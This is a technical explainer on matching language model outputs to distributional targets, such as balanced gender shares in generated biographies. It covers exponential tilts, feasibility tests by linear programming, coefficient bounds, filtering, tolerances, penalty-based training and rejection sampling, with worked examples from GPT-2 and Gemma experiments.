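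With features of this kind, one empty region can make the whole problem infeasible. Suppose 5% of natural proteins have more strands than a certain cutoff, but no generated protein in the sample does. The corresponding feature is then 1 for every protein in the sample, so its average cannot match the target of 0.95. A coarser grid of cutoffs reduces this risk by merging regions that might be empty with their neighbours. Drawing more samples would also help, but Smith and colleagues note that sampling from Genie2 is slow.

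The base model can meet any target that has a solution in the sample, because it can produce every sampled text. It may also be able to meet a target that has no solution in the sample.

### A test by linear programming

Testing feasibility doesn't require estimating any coefficients. A linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear conditions, can settle the question directly. List the distinct feature vectors φ₁, φ₂, … and look for weights wⱼ that average to the target, making the smallest weight as large as possible:

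maximise δ subject to Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ = μ̄, Σⱼ wⱼ = 1, wⱼ ≥ δ and δ ≥ 0

If the program has no solution, the target is outside the hull. If the best δ is positive, every feature vector can keep some weight, so the target is in the relative interior and finite coefficients exist. If the best δ is zero, at least one feature vector must have weight zero, so the target is on the boundary. For the biographies, the test gives these results:

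| Kinds the base model can write | Sports | Women | Best δ | Position of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Relative interior |
| All four | 90% | 90% | 0.05 | Relative interior |
| All four | 100% | 50% | 0 | Boundary |
| No sportswomen | 50% | 50% | 0 | Boundary |
| No sportswomen | 90% | 90% | None | Outside |

The publisher will also want to know which targets conflict. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that if no weights work, there is a direction v that separates the target from all the feature vectors. A second linear program finds it:

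maximise t subject to v·μ̄ − v·φⱼ ≥ t for every j and −1 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

A positive t proves that the target is infeasible. In the last row of the table, the answer is v = (1, 1) with t = 0.8, meaning that no text scores more than 1 for sports and women combined, but the targets require an average of 1.8. With dozens of features, the large entries of v show which combination of targets is infeasible.

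For a target on the boundary, t is zero and the second program may return v = 0, which gives no direction. In that case, the solver's multipliers for the moment conditions of the first program give a direction once their signs are reversed. Texts that score below the target in this direction must have probability zero. For example, if the four professions could not overlap, v = (1, 1, 1, 1) would be such a direction, and the texts scoring below the target would be the biographies without a profession.

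The test takes little compute by the standards of this field. With 30 features and 100,000 samples, the first program has about 100,000 unknowns and 31 equations, which is routine for modern solvers. The result applies only to the feature vectors supplied, so testing the base model rather than a sample requires a list of all the feature combinations the model can produce. For a few features with clear meanings, someone may be able to write that list by hand.

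### Features without an upper limit

So far we have assumed that the number of possible texts is finite. If length is unlimited, a target can lie well inside the feasible set and still have no closest distribution.

Suppose the feature is text length and the base model's lengths are heavy-tailed, meaning that the share of texts above a given length falls slowly as that length grows. Specifically, every text has at least 100 tokens, and the share of texts longer than n tokens is (100/n)². The average length is then about 200 tokens, and the publisher asks for an average of 300.

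An exponential tilt multiplies the weight of a text of n tokens by e^(λn), and a positive λ favours long texts. For any positive λ, e^(λn) grows faster than any power of n, while the base probability of length n shrinks only like 1/n³, so the normalising constant is infinite. The average length stays at 200 if λ is zero and falls if λ is negative.

One might hope that some other distribution is closest, but there is none. Mix the base model with a tiny share t of texts longer than n tokens, keeping these texts in their base proportions. Their average length is 2n, so the mixture has an average of 300 if

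t = 100/(2n − 200)

The long texts alone have a KL divergence of 2 ln(n/100) from the base model. Since KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the base model is at most t times that amount.

| Extra texts longer than | Share of extra texts, t | Divergence at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.5% | 0.047 nats |
| 1 million tokens | 0.005% | 0.00092 nats |
| 100 million tokens | 0.00005% | 0.000014 nats |

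The divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it is exactly zero only for the base model, whose average is 200. For any distribution that meets the target, there is another with rarer and longer extra texts that has a lower divergence.

For their theorem, Smith and colleagues assume that the set of coefficients with a finite normalising constant is open, meaning that any coefficient in the set can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving it. That condition fails here because the set consists of zero and all negative numbers, so any increase from zero leaves it. In this heavy-tailed example, the chance of stopping at the next token falls roughly as 2/n as the text length n grows. Suppose instead that a model ends the text with probability 1/200 after every token. Its average length is also 200, but long texts become exponentially rare, and the condition holds. A coefficient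 of about 0.0017 then raises the average to 300, at a divergence of 0.095 nats.

A limit on length removes the problem because it leaves only finitely many texts, but a very high limit gives a solution that few publishers would want. With a limit of a million tokens, the tilt leaves ordinary biographies almost unchanged and raises the average mostly through the roughly one text in 10,000 that has several hundred thousand tokens or more. A publisher who wants typical biographies to be longer should choose a different feature, such as whether a text has more than 250 tokens.

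### How large can the coefficients get?

As a target approaches the boundary, its coefficients grow. Their growth rate affects how wide a range a search must cover and whether they become large enough to cause numerical problems.

An older bound, which Straszak and Vishnoi set out to improve, depends on the distance η between the target and the boundary. For a uniform distribution over a set of N feature vectors, the length of the coefficient vector is at most log N / η. The same reasoning works for other base models. At the best λ the dual is at least zero, because it is zero at λ = 0. Moving from the target a distance η in the direction of λ stays within the feasible set, so some feature vector scores at least η‖λ‖ more than the target, where ‖λ‖ is the length of λ. If every feature vector has a base probability of at least m, the dual is at most log (1/m) − η‖λ‖. It follows that

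‖λ‖ ≤ log (1/m) / η

For "half sports and half women", this bound is 9.2, while the true length is 3.1. The bound becomes almost useless near the boundary. When 99.9999% of biographies must be about sports, it is about 1.6 million, but the actual coefficient is 15.2. The bound grows like 1/η, whereas the coefficient in this example grows only like log(1/η). On the boundary itself, the bound is infinite.

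Straszak and Vishnoi avoid the distance η by accepting a slightly imperfect solution. They prove that for every target in the feasible set, including those on the boundary, there are coefficients that bring the dual within ε of its highest value and whose length is at most a constant times

k^(3/2) · M · (L + log N + log (k/ε))

Here k is the number of features, N is the number of possible feature vectors, and L is the logarithm of 1/m, where m is the smallest base probability of any feature vector. M measures how complex the feasible set's shape is. It is the smallest whole number such that inequalities with whole-number coefficients between −M and M can describe all the flat sides of the set. For a square or a cube, M is 1.

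Since the gap between the dual and its maximum equals D(p‖p_λ), these coefficients give a tilt p_λ within ε nats of the information projection p. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 adds only a fixed amount to the bound. Similarly, for the hybrid target of "all sports and half women", coefficients of 8.8 for sports and 2.9 for women bring the tilt within 0.001 nats of the solution, and the sports coefficient only has to rise to 15.7 to bring it within 0.000001 nats. This supports Khalifa and colleagues' decision to cut off runaway coefficients at a threshold, provided the threshold is high enough.

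The proof works by trimming an oversized set of coefficients:

1. Start from coefficients that nearly maximise the dual, however large they are, and find the corner of the feasible set that they favour most.
2. Write the coefficients as a sum of directions perpendicular to the flat sides that meet at this corner, each with a non-negative weight. Farkas' lemma guarantees that this is possible.
3. Reduce every weight above a certain level Δ to Δ.

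Trimming is nearly harmless because the features are whole numbers. A text that does not lie on a given side falls short of it by at least 1, so a weight of Δ makes the text less likely by a factor of at least e^Δ. Increasing the weight further would suppress texts that already have little effect. This argument applies to 0/1 features and star ratings, but not directly to graded features such as a classifier's score.

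The factor M can make the bound very large. Straszak and Vishnoi construct sets of moderately sized integer features for which every nearly optimal coefficient vector is longer than any polynomial in k and log(1/ε). The construction uses extremely flat shapes, in which one corner is exponentially close to the opposite side. They leave open whether such an example exists with only 0/1 features.

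## What can replace a target that cannot be met exactly?

If a target lies on the boundary of the feasible set, some distribution meets it, but no finite coefficients produce that distribution. The publisher can usually still get it exactly by removing the forbidden texts before fitting. If the target lies outside the set, no distribution meets it, so the publisher has to change some part of the specification.

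### Filter first, then tilt

With hybrid constraints, the infinite coefficients do only one job, which is to delete texts, and a filter can do that instead. Let S be the set of texts that satisfy every pointwise constraint, a(S) their share under the base model, and a_S the base model restricted to S and renormalised. The earlier proof for pointwise constraints gives, for any distribution p that produces only texts in S,

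D(p‖a) = D(p‖a_S) − log a(S)

The last term is the same for every such p, so the p closest to a_S is also closest to a. The publisher can therefore discard all texts outside S and fit finite coefficients to the rest. For "all sports and half women", the only coefficient needed is ln 19 ≈ 2.94, for women.

Filtering after the fit changes the moments again, so filtering should come first. *FRESH* (Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning for a method that adjusts simulated patients to match the published results of clinical trials. The method first restricts the simulated patients to those eligible for the trial, then solves for the coefficients.

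Filtering leaves fewer samples for fitting the coefficients. Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 texts to fit theirs, and about 1.2% of their model's biographies were about scientists, so a filter for science would leave about 240 texts. If women were as rare among the scientists as in the model's biographies overall, about 18 of the 240 texts would be about women, and the fitted share of women would have a standard error of roughly six percentage points. The remedy is to draw more texts, or to draw them from a model that writes about scientists more often.

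The publisher also has to know which texts to remove, which is easy if a program can check each constraint. If the targets exclude texts only in combination, the linear program that tests feasibility gives the direction in which those texts score too low.

### Capping the coefficients

Khalifa and colleagues instead let the coefficients grow until they reach a threshold. Suppose the publisher caps the sports coefficient at L and adjusts the other so that exactly half of the biographies are about women. For large L, the share of biographies that are not about sports is about 6.4 · e^(−L).

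| Cap on the sports coefficient | Non-sports biographies per million |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 290 |
| 15 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.013 |

A cap that works for one property can be far too low for a rarer one. At a cap of 10, about 36% of texts would still lack the word "Wikileaks". Reducing that share to one in a million would require a cap of about 23.2.

The stopping rule can leave a much larger share of samples that violate the constraint than the cap does. Khalifa and colleagues stop once the squared gap is below 0.01. In the running example, a sports coefficient of about 4 already meets that condition, with 10% of the biographies still about something else.

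A cap suits a program that treats all constraints alike and does not need to identify which texts are forbidden. It is also good enough if the model trained on the target will break the rule more often than the target does. The filter is better if a single violation matters and a program can detect it.

### Allowing a tolerance

Neither method helps with a target outside the feasible set. The publisher can then ask for moments close to the targets. One identity covers all the usual ways of doing this. For any distribution q and any coefficients λ,

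D(q‖a) = D(q‖p_λ) + λ·E_q[φ] − log Z(λ)

so D(q‖a) is at least λ·E_q[φ] − log Z(λ), and it equals that bound only if q is the tilt p_λ.

Suppose that each moment may differ from its target by up to βᵢ. Then λ·E_q[φ] can fall below λ·μ̄ by at most Σ βᵢ|λᵢ|, and every permitted q satisfies

D(q‖a) ≥ λ·μ̄ − log Z(λ) − Σᵢ βᵢ|λᵢ|

The best coefficients maximize the right-hand side, which is the old dual function minus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, derive this correspondence as one case of a general theorem that matches every convex penalty on the moments with a penalty on the coefficients.

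If the publisher accepts anything from 45% to 55% women, the solution has exactly 45%, with λ ≈ 2.00 and a divergence of 0.41 nats, compared with 0.51 for an exact 50% target. When the base model falls outside the accepted range, the solution is always at the nearest edge, because that changes the base model least.

Raising a coefficient from zero improves the objective at a rate equal to the gap between target and moment, while the penalty offsets this at the rate βᵢ. A coefficient therefore stays at exactly zero if the other coefficients bring its moment within the tolerance. *Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (Kazama and Tsujii, 2005) describes this as automatic feature selection and uses it in classifiers that sort texts by topic.

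Tolerances make most sense for targets that are estimates. Dudík and colleagues wanted to map species' habitats from a hundred or fewer sightings, and averages from so few records almost never equal the true ones. They prove that, with k features between 0 and 1 and N records, tolerances can limit the error beyond that of the best possible tilt to about √(ln k/N) times the total size of that tilt's coefficients. This limit grows very slowly with the number of features.

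The same idea helps when a word never appears in a sample of 500 real reviews. A target of exactly zero requires a coefficient of minus infinity, though a word used in 0.7% of all reviews could be absent from the sample. If the base model uses the word in 2% of its reviews, a tolerance of 0.7 percentage points gives a coefficient of −1.06.

A tolerance must be wide enough that at least one distribution can satisfy it. If the base model never writes about sportswomen, the target of 90% sports and 90% women needs a tolerance of at least 40 points on each percentage. At exactly 40, the only possible mix is 50% sports and 50% women, which lies on the boundary and again has no finite coefficients.

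### Limits in one direction

Sometimes the publisher needs only a minimum or maximum proportion. Suppose at least a fraction μ̄ of the texts must have a property. If λ ≥ 0, then λ·E_q[φ] ≥ λ·μ̄ for every distribution q that complies, so the original dual is still a lower bound on the divergence. The publisher maximises the same function as before, but only over λ ≥ 0. If at most a fraction μ̄ may have the property, the publisher maximises over λ ≤ 0 instead.

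The coefficient is zero if the limit is already met once the other constraints hold. On its own, "at least 10% women" has a coefficient of zero, because exactly 10% of the base model's biographies are about women. Combined with "all sports", it needs a coefficient of ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75, because only 5% of the sports biographies are about women. Fuller and colleagues note that, in general, a zero coefficient means a target is not binding given the others, and that a target the base model already meets can still need a nonzero coefficient.

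One-sided limits also resolve some accidental contradictions. Three mutually exclusive categories that cover all texts cannot each have a share of exactly 33%, but each can have at least 33%. However, a one-sided limit gives the publisher no control in the other direction. A minimum of 30% women permits 90% if other constraints push the share that high.

The exact coefficients, if they exist, are useful for deciding which target to loosen, because each one is the rate at which the divergence rises as its target moves. In the original running example, the coefficients for 90% sports and 90% women are 4.33 and 5.08, so lowering the target for women by one percentage point reduces the divergence by about 0.051 nats, compared with 0.043 for sports. For targets estimated from data, Fuller and colleagues suggest multiplying each coefficient by its target's standard error before comparing them.

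### Penalising the squared miss

A tolerance fixes the permitted miss in advance. The alternative is to set a price on missing and let the optimisation decide how far to miss:

minimise ‖E_p[φ] − μ̄‖² + ρ D(p‖a)

Here ρ is the penalty weight on the divergence, so a small ρ makes missing relatively expensive. Inserting the lower bound on D(p‖a) and choosing the cheapest possible miss for each λ gives the dual

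ρ (λ·μ̄ − log Z(λ) − (ρ/4)‖λ‖²)

The squared miss has become a squared penalty on the coefficients. At the maximum,

λ = (2/ρ)(μ̄ − E_{p_λ}[φ])

so each coefficient is proportional to the amount by which its moment falls short. Targets that are hard to reach need large coefficients and are missed by the most.

The dual curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, as *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also points out. It therefore has one finite peak even if features duplicate one another or the target is impossible. Smith and colleagues prove this under the condition that the set of coefficients with a finite normalising constant is open, which holds for 0/1 features. The penalty does not help in the example of heavy-tailed text lengths, where the miss and the divergence can both get arbitrarily close to zero but cannot both be zero.

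For "half women" with ρ = 0.1, the equation becomes 0.5 − s = 0.05λ, where s is the share of women under the tilt. The solution is λ ≈ 1.83 and s ≈ 41%. The 50% target can be met exactly, but the relaxation gives 41% because going to 50% would reduce the squared miss by only 0.008 while increasing the weighted divergence by 0.018.

| ρ | λ | Share of women | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 17.5% | 32 |
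| 0.1 | 1.83 | 40.9% | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 48.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.19 | 49.9% | 0.11 |

When ρ is small, the miss is about ρ/2 times the exact coefficient, so dividing ρ by ten divides the miss by ten. Smith and colleagues prove this rate for targets inside the feasible set, if no features are redundant. For a boundary target that has a solution p, they prove only that the miss is at most √(ρ D(p‖a)). This bound can be loose. For "all sports", the share of other biographies is 15%, 2.5% and 0.35% at ρ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while the bound gives 40%, 13% and 4%.

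If the target is impossible, the moments approach the nearest attainable ones as ρ falls. For a target of 90% sports and 90% women without any sportswomen, ρ = 0.1 already gives 51.5% sportsmen and 48.4% women in other fields, with coefficients of 7.7 and 8.3. The only sign that the target is impossible is a miss of about 40 points, so it is still useful to test feasibility first.

"Nearest" depends on the units of the features. If a property has a share of 0.1% and the target is 0.05%, the squared miss is only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and will go uncorrected at almost any ρ. In one set of tests, Smith and colleagues therefore divided the feature by its base rate, so that the initial squared miss was 1 regardless of how rare the property was.

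### Training a model on the penalty

The penalty also makes it possible to train a model without estimating coefficients first. Smith and colleagues call the objective above the relax loss when p is a model with adjustable parameters. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw M samples from the current model.
2. For each sample, compute the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the base model. The average estimates the divergence. To make the update less noisy, subtract from each value the average over the other samples.
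3. Average the features over the samples, square the distance from the targets, and subtract a correction for chance.
4. Add ρ times the divergence to the corrected squared miss, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the sum.

The correction in the third step is necessary because a batch misses the target by chance even when the model is exactly right. With 100 samples from a model that writes about women half the time, the squared miss averages 0.0025, as though the share were off by five points. If φ̄ is the average over the batch, the corrected estimate is

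‖φ̄ − μ̄‖² − (1/(M(M − 1))) Σₘ ‖φ(xₘ) − φ̄‖²

For a batch with 55 women, both terms are 0.0025, so the estimate is zero. For a batch with exactly 50 women, it is slightly negative. The errors cancel over many batches.

Without the correction, training would also favour models whose features vary less. For example, with a target of 10% and batches of ten, the average uncorrected squared miss is lowest when the model's true share is 5.6%.

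At each moment, the update is the same as for an ordinary reward λ·φ(x) with a KL penalty, where λ is 2/ρ times the current shortfall. With ρ = 0.1, the reward for a biography of a woman starts at 20 × 0.4 = 8 and falls to 1.83 as the share approaches 41%. The measured shortfall determines the reward, so the trainer doesn't need to know the base model's share.

Smith and colleagues compared the relax loss with a method that estimates the coefficients from 100,000 base samples and then trains on the resulting fixed reward. They used a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, and the independent features described earlier. The fixed reward worked well with fewer than ten constraints, but beyond 30 the base samples usually gave no coefficients. With batches of 10,000 samples, the relax loss removed most of the gap to the target for up to 1,000 constraints.

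The trained models ended up farther from the base model than the exact solution is, and the excess grew in proportion to the number of constraints. The penalty can't be the cause, because the best relaxed distribution is never farther from the base model than the exact solution. If it were, the exact solution would score better, since it meets every constraint and incurs no penalty. The excess must therefore come from training that did not reach the optimum. The relax loss still did better than the fixed reward when Smith and colleagues supplied the true coefficients, so estimating them was not the fixed reward's only weakness.

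Rare properties remained difficult. In another test, the goal was to raise the frequency of a rare outcome to 80%, using batches of 100 samples. Both methods succeeded for base rates down to about one in 1,000. Below that, the relax loss came close to the exact solution in some runs and did not change the base model in others. At one in 10,000, an unchanged model would produce the outcome only about 20 times in 2,000 training steps, so success depends on a few early samples.

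The relax loss also requires choosing ρ, which Smith and colleagues did by training once for each of six to ten values. They recommend trying the fixed reward first if computing time is short. That is sensible for a handful of common properties, but there may be no fixed reward to try when there are dozens of constraints or the target lies outside the hull of the sample.

The augmented Lagrangian method removes the deliberate miss without making ρ tiny. It keeps the coefficients from one round and adds the next round's shortfall to them. With ρ = 0.1 and an exact optimisation in each round, the share of women would rise from 40.9% to 48.5% and then 49.7%. In tests by Smith and colleagues, this method did about as well as the relax loss overall, better on one problem with rare outcomes and worse on another. It also required a second setting for how often to update the coefficients. If the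 target were impossible, the coefficients would grow without limit.

### Mixing exact and soft targets

The publisher can treat each target differently. In the notation used here, Fuller and colleagues solve

minimise D(p‖a) + Σᵢ (E_p[φᵢ] − μ̄ᵢ)²/ρᵢ

where the sum covers only the soft targets and the others must hold exactly. The solution is still an exponential tilt. If the publisher filters for sports and makes "half women" a soft target with ρ = 0.1, every biography is about sports and 38% are about women.

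Their application is a model that generates patients' characteristics and survival times, adjusted to match two trials of pancreatic cancer treatments. The eligibility rules, such as an age between 18 and 75 in one of the trials, act as a filter. The reported makeup of each trial's patients and the survival rates at five dates up to 30 months are exact targets. The only soft term penalizes patients for each missing value. It has no target, so it acts like a coefficient fixed in advance. Patients with missing data keep some weight only where those with complete data cannot meet the exact targets.

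The study therefore shows how to combine a filter with exact targets, but it does not test soft targets for moments. Fuller and colleagues knew that the published survival rates were estimates from a few hundred patients. To account for this, they reconstructed approximate patient data from the published survival curves, resampled those data many times, and fitted the model exactly to each new set of rates instead of loosening the targets. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the targets matters, which a single fit with tolerances would not show. However, this method requires many fits and leaves the publisher with many models instead of one.

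In a second study, on colorectal cancer, two of the target dates were later than the longest time to progression the model could generate. No coefficient could meet those targets, and Fuller and colleagues dropped them. Making the targets soft would not have helped, because every simulated patient's disease has progressed by those dates, and a tilt cannot change the average of a feature that is the same for everyone.

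## How close can a trained model come to the target?

Once the publisher has the coefficients, the exponential tilt determines how much more likely one complete biography is than another under the target. But a language model generates text one token at a time, so it needs the target's next-token probabilities, and the formula applies only to complete texts.

Those next-token probabilities do exist. If s is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token, then

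p(y | s) = a(y | s) · V(sy) / V(s)

where V(s) is the average of exp(λ·φ(x)) over all the ways in which the base model might complete s. The tilt therefore favours tokens that tend to lead to texts with the wanted features. The trouble is that V averages over an enormous number of continuations, about 10⁹⁴ of them for just 20 more tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Khalifa and colleagues consider finding the formula the relatively simple part of the problem and sampling from it the hard part.

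### Drafting and discarding

Rejection sampling avoids V altogether. The base model writes a complete draft, a program computes its features, and the program keeps the draft with probability

exp(λ·φ(x)) / M

where M is the largest value that exp(λ·φ(x)) can take. The kept drafts follow the target exactly. If every biography must be about a woman, the program simply discards the men and keeps 10% of the drafts. If half must be about women, it keeps every woman and, as before, one man in nine, which is 0.10 + 0.90/9 = 20% of the drafts.

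The average number of drafts per kept text equals the largest factor by which the target raises any text's probability, so it is easy to work out for other targets.

| Requirement | Largest factor | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half women | 5 | 20% |
| All sports | 5 | 20% |
| All women | 10 | 10% |
| All sports and half women | 50 | 2% |
| "Wikileaks" in every GPT-2 text | 12,500 | 0.008% |
| 30 independent features, each from 50% to 80% | 1.3 million | 0.00008% |

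The last row contains only mild distributional constraints, but together they make a text with all 30 features 1.6³⁰ (about 1.3 million) times more likely, and the acceptance rule has to account for that increase.

### Why deleting forbidden words is not enough

Enforcing a ban while the model is writing takes less compute. At each step, the program sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. Every text then complies, but the distribution of texts usually differs from the target.

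Suppose a model writes sentences in two steps. It first chooses "Mosquitoes spread" or "Travellers spread", each with probability 0.5. After "Mosquitoes spread" it adds "malaria" with probability 0.9 and "dengue" with probability 0.1. After "Travellers spread" it adds "malaria" with probability 0.1 and "news" with probability 0.9. The publisher forbids the word "malaria".

| Sentence | Base model | Conditioned | Token deleted |
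|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes spread malaria | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mosquitoes spread dengue | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Travellers spread malaria | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Travellers spread news | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Conditioning doubles the probability of both permitted sentences, so the one about news stays nine times as likely as the one about dengue. Deleting the token leaves the first step at 50/50, because the forbidden token can't occur there, and then forces half of all sentences to end in "dengue". This gives a divergence from the base model of 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for conditioning. To match conditioning, the first step would have to account for the nine in ten sentences about mosquitoes that would break the rule. V provides this information in the formula above, with a value of 0.1 after "Mosquitoes spread" and 0.9 after "Travellers spread".

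Requiring a word causes the same problem. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, write texts of 30 tokens that had to contain "amazing". The divergence of the target from the base model is 6.07 nats, because only 0.23% of the model's texts contain the word. As a baseline, they forced the word into the last position whenever it had not appeared earlier. The divergence of the target from this sampler was 6.06 nats, hardly an improvement, because forcing the ending does not change the probability of texts in which "amazing" appears earlier, and these make up most of the target.

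Some cases are easy. If the constraint only concerns the opening words, the model can start from those words and continue as usual. For n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, a program can compute V exactly when the constraint is a rule about single words. This method doesn't work for neural models because they use all of the preceding text.

### A limit on next-token models

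Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, training cannot always find the right next-token probabilities, because in some cases no efficient model has them. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. Specifically, there is a base model with quickly computable next-token probabilities, and a quick test of finished texts, such that no model with quickly computable next-token probabilities has the same distribution as the base model conditioned on passing the test.

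The proof turns such a model into a solver for a problem that should be hard:

1. Let each text consist of a logical puzzle, a separator and a proposed solution. A puzzle might be "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃; not x₁ or not x₃", where every clause must come out true. The values 1, 1, 0 solve it, and 0, 1, 0 fail on the first clause. Deciding whether such a puzzle has any solution is an NP-complete problem called 3SAT, so no quick method exists if P ≠ NP.
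2. Let the base model give some probability to every puzzle with every proposed solution, right or wrong. The test checks the format and then the solution, which is quick.
3. The conditioned model produces only solved puzzles. It therefore gives positive probability to a puzzle, as the beginning of a text, only if the puzzle has a solution.
4. Suppose that an efficient next-token model had the same distribution. Anyone could run it over a puzzle and multiply its next-token probabilities. The product would be positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero if not, which would decide 3SAT quickly and contradict the assumption.

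Standard networks never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the theorem shows that allowing exact zeros would not always help.

A similar argument covers tilts with finite coefficients. A tilt that rewards correct solutions with some λ > 0 multiplies the total probability of texts that begin with a given puzzle s by V(s)/Z, where V(s) is 1 if the puzzle has no solution and greater than 1 if it has one. Comparing this factor with that of a puzzle known to be unsolvable would again decide 3SAT, provided the model's probabilities are precise enough.

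The theorem applies to matching a target exactly in a case constructed to be hard. It does not imply that balancing biographies is hard or that models cannot come close to their targets.

### Training first, filtering afterwards

Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called GUARD. They train a model π to approximate the conditioned distribution p, draw drafts from π, and discard those that fail the test. Every text that comes out complies. Write π′ for the distribution of the surviving texts and A for the share of drafts that survive. Since π′ is the information projection of π onto the compliant distributions, the Pythagorean identity gives

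D(p‖π) = D(p‖π′) − log A

The first term on the right measures how distorted the final output is, and the second measures how long the publisher waits for a usable draft. Neither can be negative, so making D(p‖π) small keeps both small. If the publisher filters the base model's drafts, the output is not distorted and the second term equals the whole divergence.

Distributional policy gradient training, which Khalifa and colleagues adapted for both kinds of constraint, trains the model π to reduce D(p‖π), its divergence from the target p. This amounts to raising the average of log π(x) over texts from the target, as ordinary supervised training would do if such texts were available. Since they are not, the method draws texts from a proposal model q and weights each by a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))/q(x), or by a(x)b(x)/q(x) when all constraints are pointwise, where b(x) is 1 for compliant texts and 0 for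 others. It then adjusts π to make each text likelier in proportion to its weight. The unknown normalizing constant Z affects only the size of the steps. At first q is the base model, and whenever π is estimated to be closer to the target than q is, π becomes the new proposal. This matters for rare properties because the base model hardly ever produces a text with a useful weight. In tests with the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", training with a fixed proposal was slower, and the gap was wider for rarer words.

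GUARD tested two constraints that the base model seldom meets. In one experiment, Gemma-2B's texts had to contain the word "amazing". In the other, a GPT-2 model trained on short stories had to continue a sad opening and end with a sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for joy.

| Constraint | Drafts kept, base model | Drafts kept, trained model | Drafts per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 |
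| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 |

For "amazing", the filtered output was still 0.63 nats from the target. Training used 800,000 drafts, but it reduces the total number of drafts once the publisher needs more than about 1,850 texts.

Two simpler ways of approximating π did worse. Asking for the word in the prompt raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts became generic and "amazing" clustered in their first few words. On a 0-to-1 score of how many phrases of up to five words the texts in a sample share, the prompted texts scored 0.156, compared with 0.032 for the target and 0.040 for the model trained by policy gradient. Filtering for the word can't fix this, since the prompted texts already contain it. Supervised training on compliant drafts from the base model stopped improving early because it had too few examples: 800,000 drafts contain only about 1,840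 uses of the word. The best recipe began with supervised training on the compliant texts among 10,000 prompted ones and then switched to policy gradients.

### Biographies from GPT-2

The earliest results for distributional constraints on a neural language model are those of Khalifa and colleagues from 2020. They are now history as far as the model is concerned, but few later papers cover as many combinations. The base model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. With a single target of 50% women, the share rose from 7.4% to 36.7%. With four professions as targets at once, the results were:

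| Profession | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

In four hybrid experiments, all biographies had to belong to one profession and half had to be about women, who again started from 7.4%.

| Profession | Before | After (target 100%) | Women after (target 50%) |
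|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table, but by too little to matter. The text gives 35.6% for women and 20.3% for science after training, and 10.0% for art before training.

Every share moved toward its target, but all the large increases stopped well short. The models met the pointwise constraint less often for professions that had been rarer before training. The share of women reached only 29% to 38% against a target of 50%, and one in four texts from the science model was not about science. These results contradict the statement by Khalifa and colleagues that the hybrid experiments raised each feature by just the right amount to reach the desired values.

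The training objective helps to explain such shortfalls. If a model has the right probabilities within each group but writes about women 36.7% of the time instead of 50%, its divergence from the target is

0.5 · ln (0.5/0.367) + 0.5 · ln (0.5/0.633) ≈ 0.037 nats

per text. The model's errors in ordinary word choice can easily cost more than that, as the 0.63 nats left over in the "amazing" experiment suggest. Training that minimises D(p‖π) therefore has little reason to correct a miss of 13 percentage points, although a reader who counts biographies would notice it.

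Similarly, a model can often miss a pointwise constraint and still have a low loss. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether plain supervised training could make GPT-2 use "amazing" in every text. They drew a million texts from the model and found 4,600 with the word. They set 500 of these aside for validation and trained on the rest. The validation loss was lowest when only 56% of the model's output contained the word. Further training raised both the percentage and the validation loss, a sign that the model was memorising its training texts.

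By GUARD's identity, a filter that removed the non-compliant 44% of the output would reduce the loss by −ln 0.56 ≈ 0.58 nats per text. For a text of 40 tokens, that is about 0.015 nats per token, which even slight memorisation can outweigh. Khalifa and colleagues take the experiment as a hint that strict compliance is hard to reach without moving far from the original model. The experiment also shows that the usual measure of fit depends little on compliance. A filter would have achieved 100% compliance by generating an average of 1.8 drafts per text.

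### Children's stories from Gemma

Smith and colleagues compared several methods on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions. The model wrote very simple stories that began by introducing a character with one of eight professions: doctor, lawyer, teacher, pilot, chef, scientist, nurse or artist. The target was an equal number of female and male characters within each profession. A program determined each character's gender from a pronoun at the start of the second sentence or, failing that, from titles and first names in the first sentence. The imbalance for each profession was the difference between the numbers of male and female characters divided by their sum.

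Khalifa and colleagues' method reduced the average imbalance by about 81%. Smith and colleagues' version of training on fixed coefficients did slightly better, and the relax loss, which penalises the squared miss, reduced the imbalance by up to 94%. If 90% of the characters in a profession were male, an 81% reduction would bring that to about 58% and a 94% reduction to about 52%. Khalifa and colleagues' method did much better here than it had on GPT-2. According to Smith and colleagues, a 2023 extension of that method by Dongyoung Go and others, which can minimise other divergences, removed less than half of the miss in its own tests.

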